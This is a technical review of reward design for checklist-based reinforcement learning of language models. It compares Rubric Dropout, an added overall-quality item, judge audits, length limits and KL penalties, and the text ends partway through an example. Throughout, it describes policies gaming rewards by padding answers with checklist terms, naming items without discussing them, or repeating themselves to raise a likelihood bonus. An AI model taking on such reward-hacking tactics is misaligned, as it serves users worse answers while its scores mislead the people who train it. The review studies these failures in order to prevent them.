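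Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which keeps the weighted sum but changes which criteria are in it from step to step. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the reward ignores a random share of the prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. All the responses in a group are scored on the same reduced checklist, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The method is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning points every time.

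They trained models of three sizes on medical and science checklists and averaged the stronger judge's scores late in training. Hiding half the criteria raised the 8B model's average from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The best scores during training barely differed between methods. Hiding criteria mainly slowed the later decline: the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points when none were. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none.

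Checklists often include several criteria that reward the same behaviour, which weakens the method. If three such criteria are each hidden independently with a 50% chance, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single runs, and in the one setting that was repeated, the scores differed by 3.1 points. In the 4B medical model, hiding half the criteria at random gave a score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, while the ordinary checklist gave 23.2. The first run produced the largest medical gain that the paper reports, which the second run did not reproduce. The 2.8-point benefit from hiding similar criteria together was also measured against the weaker run. The science gains in the 8B model are larger than this variation.

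Even where it works, Rubric Dropout doesn't stop easy points from making up for a missed decision. Each criterion keeps its usual share of the reward when averaged over many steps, and a response that satisfies many easy criteria will still do well on most random selections of criteria. The method is better suited to stopping templates that exploit a few criteria than padding that satisfies many.

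## Whether adding the item reduces padding in training

Measuring the effect of an overall-quality item in training requires training the same policy with and without it, which few researchers have done. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, for example, introduced its universal requirement after problems in early runs without it, but gives no benchmark scores for those runs. The most direct test is in an appendix to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the item made medical answers more appropriate but only slightly shorter.

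### One item on every medical checklist

The researchers appended their overall-quality item, which covers directness, scope and fit to the user, to every checklist in their medical training data. Its weight depended on how many dimensions ProRubric had made from that checklist. With K dimensions, the item makes up 1/(K + 1) of the new total:

| Dimensions | Item's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
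| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 17% |

On the car-accident checklist, whose 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, the item weighs about 58, as much as eight average criteria.

The researchers added the item to three rewards and trained Qwen3-4B three times with each. The untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness. Training lowered that score, and the last column shows how much of the loss the item recovered.

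| Reward | Appropriateness without the item | With the item | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 | 29% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 | 36% |
| Whole-checklist score | 36.7 | 44.1 | 43% |

These gains are larger than the variation between runs. With the weighted sum, the worst run that included the item scored 33.7, and the best run without it scored 28.4. The ProRubric runs don't overlap either, though the gap is under a point.

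The result is evidence against the sceptics' worst case, in which the judge scores padded answers so highly that no weight on the item can help. It also shows that adding a single line can raise appropriateness about as much as grouping the original criteria, which had raised it to 34.9 without the item.

The item and the change of formula seem to correct partly different faults. Starting from the weighted sum, the item alone adds 8.2 points, ProRubric alone adds 10.8, and the two together add 17.1, close to the 19.0 that the separate gains add up to. If both corrected the same fault, using them together would add little more than 10.8.

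The edit test on the untrained model's answers supports this. With ProRubric or the overall-quality item alone, naming a concrete item without discussing it still raised the score by 2 to 3 points. With both together, the same edit lowered the score by 3.9 points. No other reward tested clearly penalised an empty mention. The combination also raised the penalty for recommending a needless test from 5.8 points to 9.4.

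### Most of the extra length remains

The item did much less to shorten the answers. The untrained model averaged about 3,000 characters.

| Reward | Mean length without the item | With the item | Share of the extra length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 10,600 | 13% |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 9,200 | 9% |

Even with the item, the weighted-sum policy wrote three and a half times as much as the untrained model. The item removed only an eighth of the text that training had added. Length is a rough measure of padding, but the reduction should have been larger if the item had largely stopped the policy from padding its answers.

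Adding the item reversed a larger share of the loss in appropriateness than of the increase in length, so some of the benefit probably came from something other than shorter responses. A policy can put its main advice first, or fit that advice to the user's circumstances, without writing much less. The researchers don't report which of the physicians' criteria improved, so this explanation is untested.

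When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the shorter answers, they had not lost checklist content. Coverage rose from 32.1 to 33.7 with the weighted sum and from 35.0 to 35.3 with ProRubric. When Doubao-lite graded them, coverage fell by 1.8 points with each, but Doubao-lite tended to favour longer answers in the paper's comparisons. Any loss is small, so developers have little reason to fear that an item about scope will remove useful content from medical answers.

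The item's weight helps explain why so much text remained. On the car-accident checklist, padding that makes the judge 50 percentage points more likely to fail the response on the item still raises the expected reward if it satisfies more than four additional criteria. With 32 criteria available, a long answer can often satisfy that many.

Giving the item more weight might have shortened the answers further, but the researchers tried only one wording and one rule for setting the weight. Much of the remaining length may be correct but unrequested material. The edit test did not cover such material with the item in place.

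### Reasons to discount the gain

The researchers leave the item out of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria. Without the item, the reward largely omitted the qualities that appropriateness measured. Adding it trains the policy on a general version of those qualities, so performance on the physicians' criteria should improve somewhat, just as training on checklists raises coverage.

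Even with the overlap, a policy that meets more of the physicians' criteria is more useful if those criteria describe what patients need. But the test can't show whether the item also improves qualities that neither the item nor those criteria mention. A rubric-free comparison between policies trained with and without the item would help, ideally with people as judges. The paper's rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model include only policies trained without the item.

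The size of the gain also depends on which model scores the answers:

| Scoring model | Untrained | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with the item | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.2 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 19% |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 32% |

Adding the item improved the scores from all three graders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave almost the same score to the policy trained with the item and the one trained with the original criteria grouped, but GPT-5.6-luna gave the grouped policy 22.4, a gain more than twice as large as the item's. The researchers use GPT-5.6-luna only to rank policies because its scores are much lower, but even the ranking favours the view that the weighted sum is a larger fault than the lack of the item.

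Another complication is that every run already penalised very long answers. The deduction from the reward began once an answer passed 4,096 tokens and grew steadily to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. Assuming roughly four characters per token, the average trained answer was well below 4,096 tokens, so the penalty mainly affected the longest answers.

The penalty applied both with and without the item, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But the item alone may not have been enough to discourage exhaustive answers, which can fail a yes/no item and still score higher overall. The experiment doesn't show how the item would perform without the penalty.

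The test also covers only medicine and only the 4-billion-parameter model. Checklist training did the most damage in medicine, so the item had the most to recover there. In science, the two rubric-free judges disagreed, so an item's effect could depend heavily on the judge. The paper does not give scores for the item at intermediate training steps, so it is unclear whether the item prevents the steep early fall in appropriateness or only limits the later decline.

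### A separate overall score that fades during training

Weng and colleagues tested a separate overall score instead of an added item. Their full reward has three parts:

R = (C + P + α·G) / (2 + α)

As before, C is the checklist score and G is the overall grade. Criteria that are partly met get half credit in C. P is the share of the prompt's machine-checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a required phrase, that the response meets. Prompts with no such requirements use the earlier two-part formula, which leaves out P.

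The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0:

α = max(0, 1 − t/800)

where t is the training step. Since training lasted about 800 steps, the overall grade's share of the reward changed as follows:

| Step | α | Share without machine-checkable requirements | Share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 33% |
| 200 | 0.75 | 43% | 27% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 33% | 20% |
| 600 | 0.25 | 20% | 11% |
| 800 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

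Weng and colleagues chose this schedule because they expected the policy's responses to become more alike in general quality, which would make the overall grade less useful for telling them apart. The schedule is reasonable if the grade is meant to teach basic helpfulness, but it is a poor defence against padding. If padding raises the checklist score by 0.1, the overall grade must fall by 1 point out of 10 to cancel that gain at the start of training, by 2 points at step 400 and by 4 points at step 600. By the end, no fall in the grade can cancel it.

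Giving the grade more weight early in training could still help, because most of the drop in appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* happened in the first 50 of 300 steps. But a policy that avoided padding early could start padding later, when the grade counts for little. Weng and colleagues did not try any other schedule, such as a constant weight.

To isolate what each part contributed, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations of the parts, keeping the prompts and all other settings the same. The roughly 13,000 prompts covered detailed instructions, writing and decisions under uncertainty. Two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, use programs to check whether responses follow explicit instructions.

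| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Checklist | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Checklist and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Checklist, overall score and program checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Adding the overall score raised the average by only 0.6 points. The gain on each benchmark was 1 point or less, about as much as scores varied across repeated runs. Program checks added another 2.1 points, mostly on IFEval, which tests the kind of requirement these checks enforce. The overall score on its own did almost as well as the checklist on IFEval but much worse on WritingBench, where it scored 53.2.

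This is weak evidence on whether the item reduces padding, because the experiment didn't measure padding. A program that checks for a required phrase gives a padded answer the same score as a focused one. WritingBench uses a judge, but it scores writing, where checklist training had improved answers without the overall-quality item. The paper doesn't report the length or readability of the trained policies' answers.

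The judges' instructions weren't aimed at padding either. When marking a criterion, the judge had to ignore verbosity unless the criterion mentioned it. For the overall grade, it considered helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and didn't have to consider depth or level of detail. That may have kept it from rewarding length for its own sake, but the overall-grade prompt had no explicit instruction to mark an answer down for saying too much.

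The policy may also have had less incentive to pad. GPT-5, which wrote the checklists, was instructed to avoid criteria that a response could satisfy through keyword stuffing, templates or excessive length, and to favour criteria about whether the parts of an answer support one another. If those instructions worked, the overall score had less padding to correct than it would in the medical datasets, where most of the weight is on criteria that reward a response for including something.

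Another difference from GRPO limited how far the policy could exploit small biases in the grade. After subtracting the group's average reward, Weng and colleagues multiply by 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of four equally good responses, where headings raised two rewards from 0.60 to 0.62, the advantages would be +0.06 and −0.06, compared with +1 and −1 under GRPO. In a preliminary run, this version also improved faster than the one with division, though that comparison was of general progress rather than padding.

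### Better rankings did not mean much better training

The overall grade looks far more useful when the task is to rank existing answers. On RewardBench v2, a benchmark that tests whether a scorer can pick out the best response, the checklist alone scored 77.0, the overall grade alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. On the Focus category, which tests for on-topic answers, the combination scored 82.8, compared with 77.5 for the checklist and 77.7 for the overall grade. The pattern was the same with a weaker judge.

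These results support the idea that a judge reading the whole response notices things that separate criteria miss. But the gain was 7.7 points in ranking and only 0.6 in training. Part of the reason may be that α stayed at 1 in the ranking test but averaged 0.5 in training. The two tests also measured different things.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to training results. Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model, scored 84.1 on RewardBench v2, almost the same as the checklist and overall grade together, and 98.4 on the Focus category. But the policy trained on its scores averaged 44.2 on the three training benchmarks, below the 47.2 achieved with the checklist alone. A judge that recognises focused answers in a fixed set therefore may not produce the best policy when used as a reward.

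Weng and colleagues also ran a blind comparison between the starting model and the policy trained on the full reward. On 150 writing and general prompts, most of the three non-expert annotators preferred the trained policy's answer 51% of the time and the starting model's 9%, with ties on the rest. Most of the four model judges preferred the trained policy's answer 63% of the time. These results show that the full method improved the answers, but not that the overall score contributed, because there was no policy trained on the checklist alone.

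*RLMR* (2025), a method for creative writing, has the same attribution problem. It combines a check that the response meets every constraint with a quality score from a model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. Its policy beat both of the paper's baselines in comparisons of overall performance. This result is encouraging for mixed rewards in writing but provides little evidence about padding in medical advice.

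### Adding an overall judgment when answers are too short

Other researchers have added an overall judgment to rewards based only on program checks. The usual problem with those rewards is that the policy meets the formal requirements but leaves out much of the answer, which is the reverse of the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found with checklists.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) proposed adding a general reward model's score to counter this. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) tried several corrections, including a judge's grade and a direct penalty on length. It got its best results by penalising answers that a reward model scored below a threshold. Each prompt had its own threshold, which was the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. A similar threshold might help an overall-quality item distinguish between responses that would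 all pass, or all fail, a fixed standard. However, the paper chose its method by scores on ruIFEval, a test of instruction following, so its ablation doesn't establish that the answers became better overall.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, also measured quality when they trained policies in five configurations on requirements that a program could check. On average, the policies went from meeting the requirements of 27.0% of IFBench prompts to 44.9%, but a judge's rating of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The smallest model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

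For two of the models, they then added a bonus of 0.1 for responses that met at least one requirement and received an above-average grade. The grade came either from the untrained policy itself or from a larger model. The table gives results on two instruction-following benchmarks that the bonus did not directly train on:

| Reward | Tülu 3 8B: AdvancedIF criteria met | Tülu 3 8B: FollowBench, all constraints met | Qwen3-4B: AdvancedIF criteria met | Qwen3-4B: FollowBench, all constraints met |
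|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 70.4 | 65.3 | 77.8 | 67.7 |
| Program checks | 65.6 | 58.9 | 78.0 | 68.9 |
| With bonus from the untrained policy | 71.4 | 60.3 | 80.8 | 70.0 |
| With bonus from the larger model | 70.5 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 66.1 |

For Tülu 3 8B, the bonus recovered all of the loss on AdvancedIF but only part of the loss on FollowBench. Qwen3-4B had lost nothing on these benchmarks, and the bonus improved three of its four scores. The two policies trained with the larger judge received quality ratings of 5.43 and 5.32 on IFBench. But those ratings came from the same prompt as the bonus, so they overlap with the reward even more closely than the physicians' criteria overlap with the medical item.

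A small overall judgment can therefore protect quality when the rest of the reward doesn't measure it. The result does not carry over easily to checklists, because the judge's prompt listed depth and creativity as criteria but not conciseness. When program checks push a policy towards very short answers, a judge that rewards depth counteracts that pressure. If a checklist already rewards long answers, adding the same judge could increase padding.

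Another experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows that a second score can create a new problem. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus instead of a judge's grade. The bonus rose with the probability the untrained model assigned to the answer, given the request without its added requirements. The policy learned to repeat itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 from training with program checks alone.

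They fixed this by giving a fixed bonus only when the probability fell within a range set by two of the untrained model's own answers. Above that range the policy got no reward at all, so it no longer gained by pushing the second score higher. Quality then stayed at 4.01 and the average length at 550 tokens. A yes/no overall-quality item gives some of the same protection, because a response that already passes can earn nothing more from it, whereas a graded score can keep rewarding any feature the judge likes.

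## Whether the item detects poor answers or only long ones

In training, the overall-quality item made medical answers more appropriate but left most of their extra length. That doesn't show that the judge could tell good answers from poor ones. A judge that failed answers just for containing extra material would also offset the checklist's incentive to pad, but the policy would learn nothing from it about which advice matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* audited the judge's verdicts on the item to find out what they depend on.

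### What makes the judge fail an answer

The training judge, a small commercial model called Doubao-mini, marked the item on the untrained model's answers and on edited versions of them.

| Answers | Share that failed the item |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
| Checklist terms added | 81.7% |

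Deleting the key sentence raised the failure rate by 3.1 percentage points, hardly more than harmless rewording did. Yet an answer without its main advice often no longer answers the question, and answering the question is the item's first criterion. In the tetanus example, this would be like removing "Get a tetanus booster today or tomorrow" from the short response and still passing the rest, which is only about cleaning and covering the cut.

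Additions had a much larger effect. Adding checklist terms to the answers lowered the pass rate from 46.0% to 18.3%, so at least six in ten of the answers that had passed now failed. Inserting an inappropriate recommendation lowered the pass rate by almost the same amount. That drop does not show that the judge recognises bad advice, because it failed answers with harmless added terms just as often.

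The failure rate on the original answers is also surprisingly high, since these averaged only about 3,000 characters and came from a model that had not learned to pad. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro review a sample of the failures. It considered 52.0% of them unwarranted on the original answers, and 67.3% on answers that differed only in added detail. If the second group consists of the answers with checklist terms, and the samples are representative, the failures divide as follows:

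| Answers | Total failures | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| Checklist terms added | 81.7% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

On these figures, nearly all the additional failures were mistakes. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have passed too many answers. In a separate test, it judged medical answers only on the narrower question of whether they kept to helpful material and avoided repetition. The pass rate fell by 17 points when the researchers named an extra item in the answers, and by 25 when they added unrequested substance. No physicians checked either set of verdicts.

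The review also covered only answers the judge failed, so it can't show how many poor answers the judge passed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a checklist, measured against trusted labels. The only estimate for the overall-quality item is of wrongful failures, and it comes from another model.

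### How the item changes the price of each edit

The edit test puts these verdicts in terms of reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Reward | Name an item | Name only a topic | Meet a criterion in part | Add a needless test | Delete the key advice | Reword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Weighted sum with the item | +3.0 | −1.6 | +1.9 | −4.6 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
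| Grouped, original wording | −0.3 | +0.6 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Whole-checklist score | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.9 | −4.5 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| ProRubric | +2.2 | −3.8 | +3.3 | −5.8 | −2.2 | +1.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | +1.8 | −1.2 | +1.8 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| ProRubric with the item | −3.9 | −7.6 | +0.4 | −9.4 | −0.2 | +1.1 |

With the overall-quality item included, the weighted sum penalises a needless test about as heavily as the whole-checklist score does, but it still rewards an empty mention more than that score does.

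Adding the item does not increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. If anything, the penalty shrank, from 0.9 to 0.5 points under the weighted sum and from 2.2 to 0.2 under ProRubric. These differences are close to the noise from rewording, but they would be expected because the item takes up part of the total reward and its score barely changes when the advice is deleted, so the criteria that do respond count for less.

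Padding increases the reward if it wins more than v·d extra criteria, where v is the item's weight and d is the fall in its pass rate. In the audit, the pass rate fell by 0.277 when the answers gained checklist terms. On a checklist of 27 equal criteria, with an item that weighs as much as nine of them, that fall offsets about 2.5 criteria, so padding would have to win at least three extra criteria to increase the reward.

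The high failure rate on ordinary answers limits the item further. Because only 46% of the original answers pass, d can't exceed 0.46, so an item worth nine criteria can offset a gain of at most about four. Adding correct but unrequested material gains about six on average. It would therefore raise the average score of the untrained model's answers even if the judge failed every padded version.

By the same calculation, an empty mention should lose reward because it wins only about two criteria, but in the edit test it gained 3.0 points. For a checklist with four ProRubric dimensions, where the item weighs a quarter as much as all the other criteria together, that gain implies that the item's pass rate fell by only about 14 points. The researchers may have added more terms in the audit than in the edit test, or the judge may have been more lenient in the edit test. Either way, the item probably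 offsets fewer than 2.5 criteria when a policy adds a single mention.

### Length, added material or errors

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the item "acts on length rather than on errors". The evidence that it does not act on errors is good for errors of omission but weaker for errors in what an answer recommends. By the same calculation from the edit test, adding a needless test lowered the item's pass rate by about 24 points under the weighted sum, compared with 14 for adding an empty mention. That would mean the judge penalized bad content more heavily. But under ProRubric the figures are 24 and 28, so the difference may be noise.

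The audit can't establish that the judge penalises length itself, because no edit changed length alone. Naming a drug or recommending a test may take only a few words, so the judge could be failing answers because something in them looks out of place, which is closer to the item's criterion. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing a good recommendation with a bad one of equal length, or by repeating a sentence the answer already contains.

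The small drop in length during training doesn't show whether the judge was reacting to quality or only to length either. Even if it was reacting only to length, the item's limited weight or ties between verdicts could explain why the drop was small. If the verdicts are independent and the pass rate is 18.3%, all eight responses fail in about 20% of groups, and the item then gives the policy no reason to prefer the shorter ones. Trained policies' answers are several times as long as those in the audit, so they may fail even more often.

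Whatever triggers the judge's strictness, it partly offsets the excess credit the checklist gives for additions. This could explain why appropriateness improved even though about half of the reviewed failing verdicts on ordinary answers were unwarranted. Unwarranted failing verdicts could also teach a policy to drop useful detail, but there was little sign of this in the medical runs.

### How reliably judges apply broad criteria

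The audit covers one judge and one wording, but other studies suggest that some of its results are typical. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective language and criteria that combine several requirements. An overall-quality item has both features by design. When a response fails the item, a developer can't tell whether the response missed the question, went out of scope or didn't suit the user.

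A broad criterion can still be reliable. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the people's agreement with one another. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66%. Judges may therefore handle a general question about whether an answer does its job better than questions that depend on taste.

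*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar contrast in 100 samples of research plans, each assessed by three experts. Three frontier judges agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time about which of two plans better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time about which was clearer to carry out. The judges were also much stricter than the experts on individual criteria. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "unmet" verdicts but only 22% to 49% of their "met" verdicts, so the strictness in the medical audit may not be peculiar to Doubao-mini.

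Judges don't err in this direction on every kind of criterion. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with their panel on specific medical criteria, it wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly failed to credit 6.8%. A developer who changes judges could therefore upset the balance between a lenient checklist and a strict overall-quality item without noticing.

Verbosity is hard to judge even when nothing else is being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and people agreed only moderately on how verbose a single response was, with an intraclass correlation of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement improved when the researchers averaged ratings over many responses from each model. A training reward can't use such averages because it must score each response separately.

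*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result with older models. GPT-4o rewrote answers about Wikipedia topics to add repetition and filler, and three people rated how concise the answers were. A GPT model's conciseness scores, from 0 to 10, did not correlate significantly with the human ratings (−0.11). When the model chose the more concise of two answers, it agreed with people only 39% of the time.

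Researchers got better results by having a model shorten each answer and measuring how much it could remove. The amount removed had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.63 with human ratings, depending on the model, and the method picked the same answer as people in 90% to 94% of pairs. However, the study drew on only 50 Wikipedia pages, and the padded answers were always longer, so a simple word count, which the researchers did not test, might have done as well. Padding with true, relevant material would also be harder to catch this way, because the shortening model would have to identify that material as unnecessary.

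### Changing the wording, the scale or the judge

More detailed wording can make verdicts more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that judges' scores varied less across differently worded prompts when the instructions spelled out the criterion.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges from three companies disagreed most. The model did not see any human ratings. On a benchmark of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between their combined scores and expert ratings was 0.501 before the rewriting and 0.494 after. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement changed reliably. The rewriting gave the criteria a clearer meaning, but not necessarily the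 one the human raters had understood.

They also found that a grader can mis-score an item worded as a fault to avoid, which is the natural wording for an item about excess. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of follow-up questions should fail this criterion, then marked it as met. This happened once, in a preliminary check, but it is a reason to word an item as something the response should do.

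An instruction about excess may also have little effect in training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the training judge applied seven general guidelines to each criterion, including one that the plan should meet the requirement without unnecessary cost or complexity. Training improved the plans on most of the guidelines but made them worse on this one. It was also one of the guidelines on which frontier judges agreed least. In machine learning and a mix of other fields, their agreement beyond chance was 0.18 to 0.25, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 on whether a plan covered everything a criterion required.

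Because the judge in the medical audit rarely detected missing advice, a developer could add a more specific item that tells the judge to work out what the user most needs to hear, then check that the response says it clearly. Scope could be a separate item, so that the scores show which of the two a response failed. No one has tested whether a judge would detect the deletions with these items.

A graded scale could still penalise padding in the 54% of ordinary answers that already fail. In the item response study, a 5-point scale made scores modestly more reliable for several qualities of dialogue, but a 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

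Even reliable grades may not match people's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included a sample of assistant replies that people had rated on graded scales. Three fast language models matched people's grades 39% to 55% of the time, while a baseline that always gave the same grade matched them 60% of the time. Some of the judges' error was consistent harshness, which matters less in training because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. Grades can also weaken a useful penalty. In the edit test, allowing partial credit on ProRubric's dimensions cut the penalty for a needless test from 5.8 points to 2.7.

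A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes on specific criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, wrongful credits fell from 10.3% to 4.8% and wrongful refusals from 6.8% to 3.2%, but the remaining mistakes were of much the same kinds. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried more expensive models from the same three companies. On the cases where a typed decision model had been most confidently wrong, the more expensive models repeated its answer 95% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent.

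A more accurate judge could even make the overall-quality item a weaker deterrent to padding. If the item failed only the answers whose failures DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered warranted, it would pass about 74% of the original answers and 73% of those with added checklist terms, so it would hardly discourage the additions. Each verdict might be reasonable, since one extra mention does little harm to an answer. But GRPO rewards small additions repeatedly, and a judge that allows each one may not fail the policy's answers until they are already long.

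## Whether a limit on length would do the same work

An overall-quality item relies on a judge, who may fail to notice padding. A developer could limit length instead, since a program can count words exactly, however polished the prose is. If padded answers are worse because they are long, a limit should recover most of the lost quality. Experts liked research plans from a model trained under a strict word limit, but in medicine a lower limit made answers much shorter and hardly more appropriate.

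### A word limit on research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Each goal came with ten criteria drawn from a published paper, and a frozen copy of the untrained model judged the plans. In early experiments, the plans grew much longer. The researchers say this happened because a longer plan is likely to address more criteria and because model judges tend to favour longer text.

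They responded by limiting the final plan to 750 words, while letting the model reason beforehand at whatever length it liked. The reward became

R = (criteria satisfied / total criteria) − f

where f is 1 if the plan is too long or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. Since the first term can't exceed 1, an overlong plan never earns more than 0. Extra criteria therefore can't make up for breaking the limit, as they can for failing an item in a weighted sum. The untrained model already followed the format more than 99% of the time, so the penalty only had to stop plans from growing.

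Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time overall, but not on every question:

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
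| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that checklist training can produce answers people prefer when length is limited. The last row shows a problem the limit did not prevent, since a plan can include several needless experiments in well under 750 words.

The limit didn't prevent reward hacking later in training either. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans also contained more unnecessary detail. The researchers used the model from step 100.

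The judge's seven general guidelines were another safeguard, because a criterion counted only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of them. Besides cost and completeness, they covered specific detail, overlooked flaws, justification, ethics and consistency. The guideline on detail forbade "claims of handling something without doing so", so an empty mention should earn nothing. Training a smaller model without the guidelines cut the share of criteria it satisfied from 29.7% to 19.8%. Claude used the same guidelines to score both versions, which favours the model trained on them. Goel and colleagues report no comparable run without the word limit, so the limit's own contribution is unknown.

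### Shorter medical answers that were no better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a length limit with an overall-quality item in medicine. The researchers kept the weighted sum, cut the response limit from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens, and trained Qwen3-4B three times. The table compares the result with that of the overall-quality item.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
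|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, halved limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum with the item | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training, which is less than the variation between runs. The overall-quality item shortened answers far less but recovered 8.2 points. Doubao-lite, the more lenient grader, gave the shorter answers 68.2 and the long ones 69.8.

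The researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". That is fair for the limit they tried, but the limit was loose. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, long enough to bury an emergency referral. At roughly four characters per token, the average answer was also well below the new limit, perhaps because the length penalty used in every run took effect at a shorter length. A limit near 3,000 characters might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

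In another test, the researchers had the trained policies answer again with a limit of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy's answer over the weighted-sum policy's in 83% of the medical pairs and 79% of the science pairs that had a clear winner. What a policy learned to write therefore still matters when both policies have the same length limit. But the weighted-sum policy's medical answers had averaged nearly 3,000 tokens, so the limit probably cut many of them off, which may have exaggerated the difference.

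### Holding the policy near its starting point

A penalty for drifting from the untrained model, usually called a KL penalty, limits length indirectly. It compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text and charges the policy more as they diverge. With the weighted sum, raising its strength, β, had these effects:

| β | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
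|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

The two milder settings removed most of the coverage gain and left the answers as long as before. The strongest setting restored most of the lost appropriateness, but the policy kept only a third of its coverage gain, so it avoided padding largely because it learned little.

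The same penalty worked better with the ProRubric reward. With β at 0.01, the ProRubric policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, and its answers averaged 4,900 characters. Its coverage matched the weighted-sum policy with the halved limit, but its appropriateness was 21 points higher. Restraining a policy seems to help more when the reward does less to encourage padding.

### How a short answer gets stuffed

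A limit controls how much a policy writes but not what it writes. The short response in the tetanus example has 27 words and scores 0.5 under the weighted sum. This response also has 27 words:

Tetanus comes from bacteria, not rust. I suggest washing the wound with soap and water and reviewing your vaccination history. Signs of infection include redness, swelling, pus and fever. Signs of tetanus include jaw stiffness and muscle spasms.

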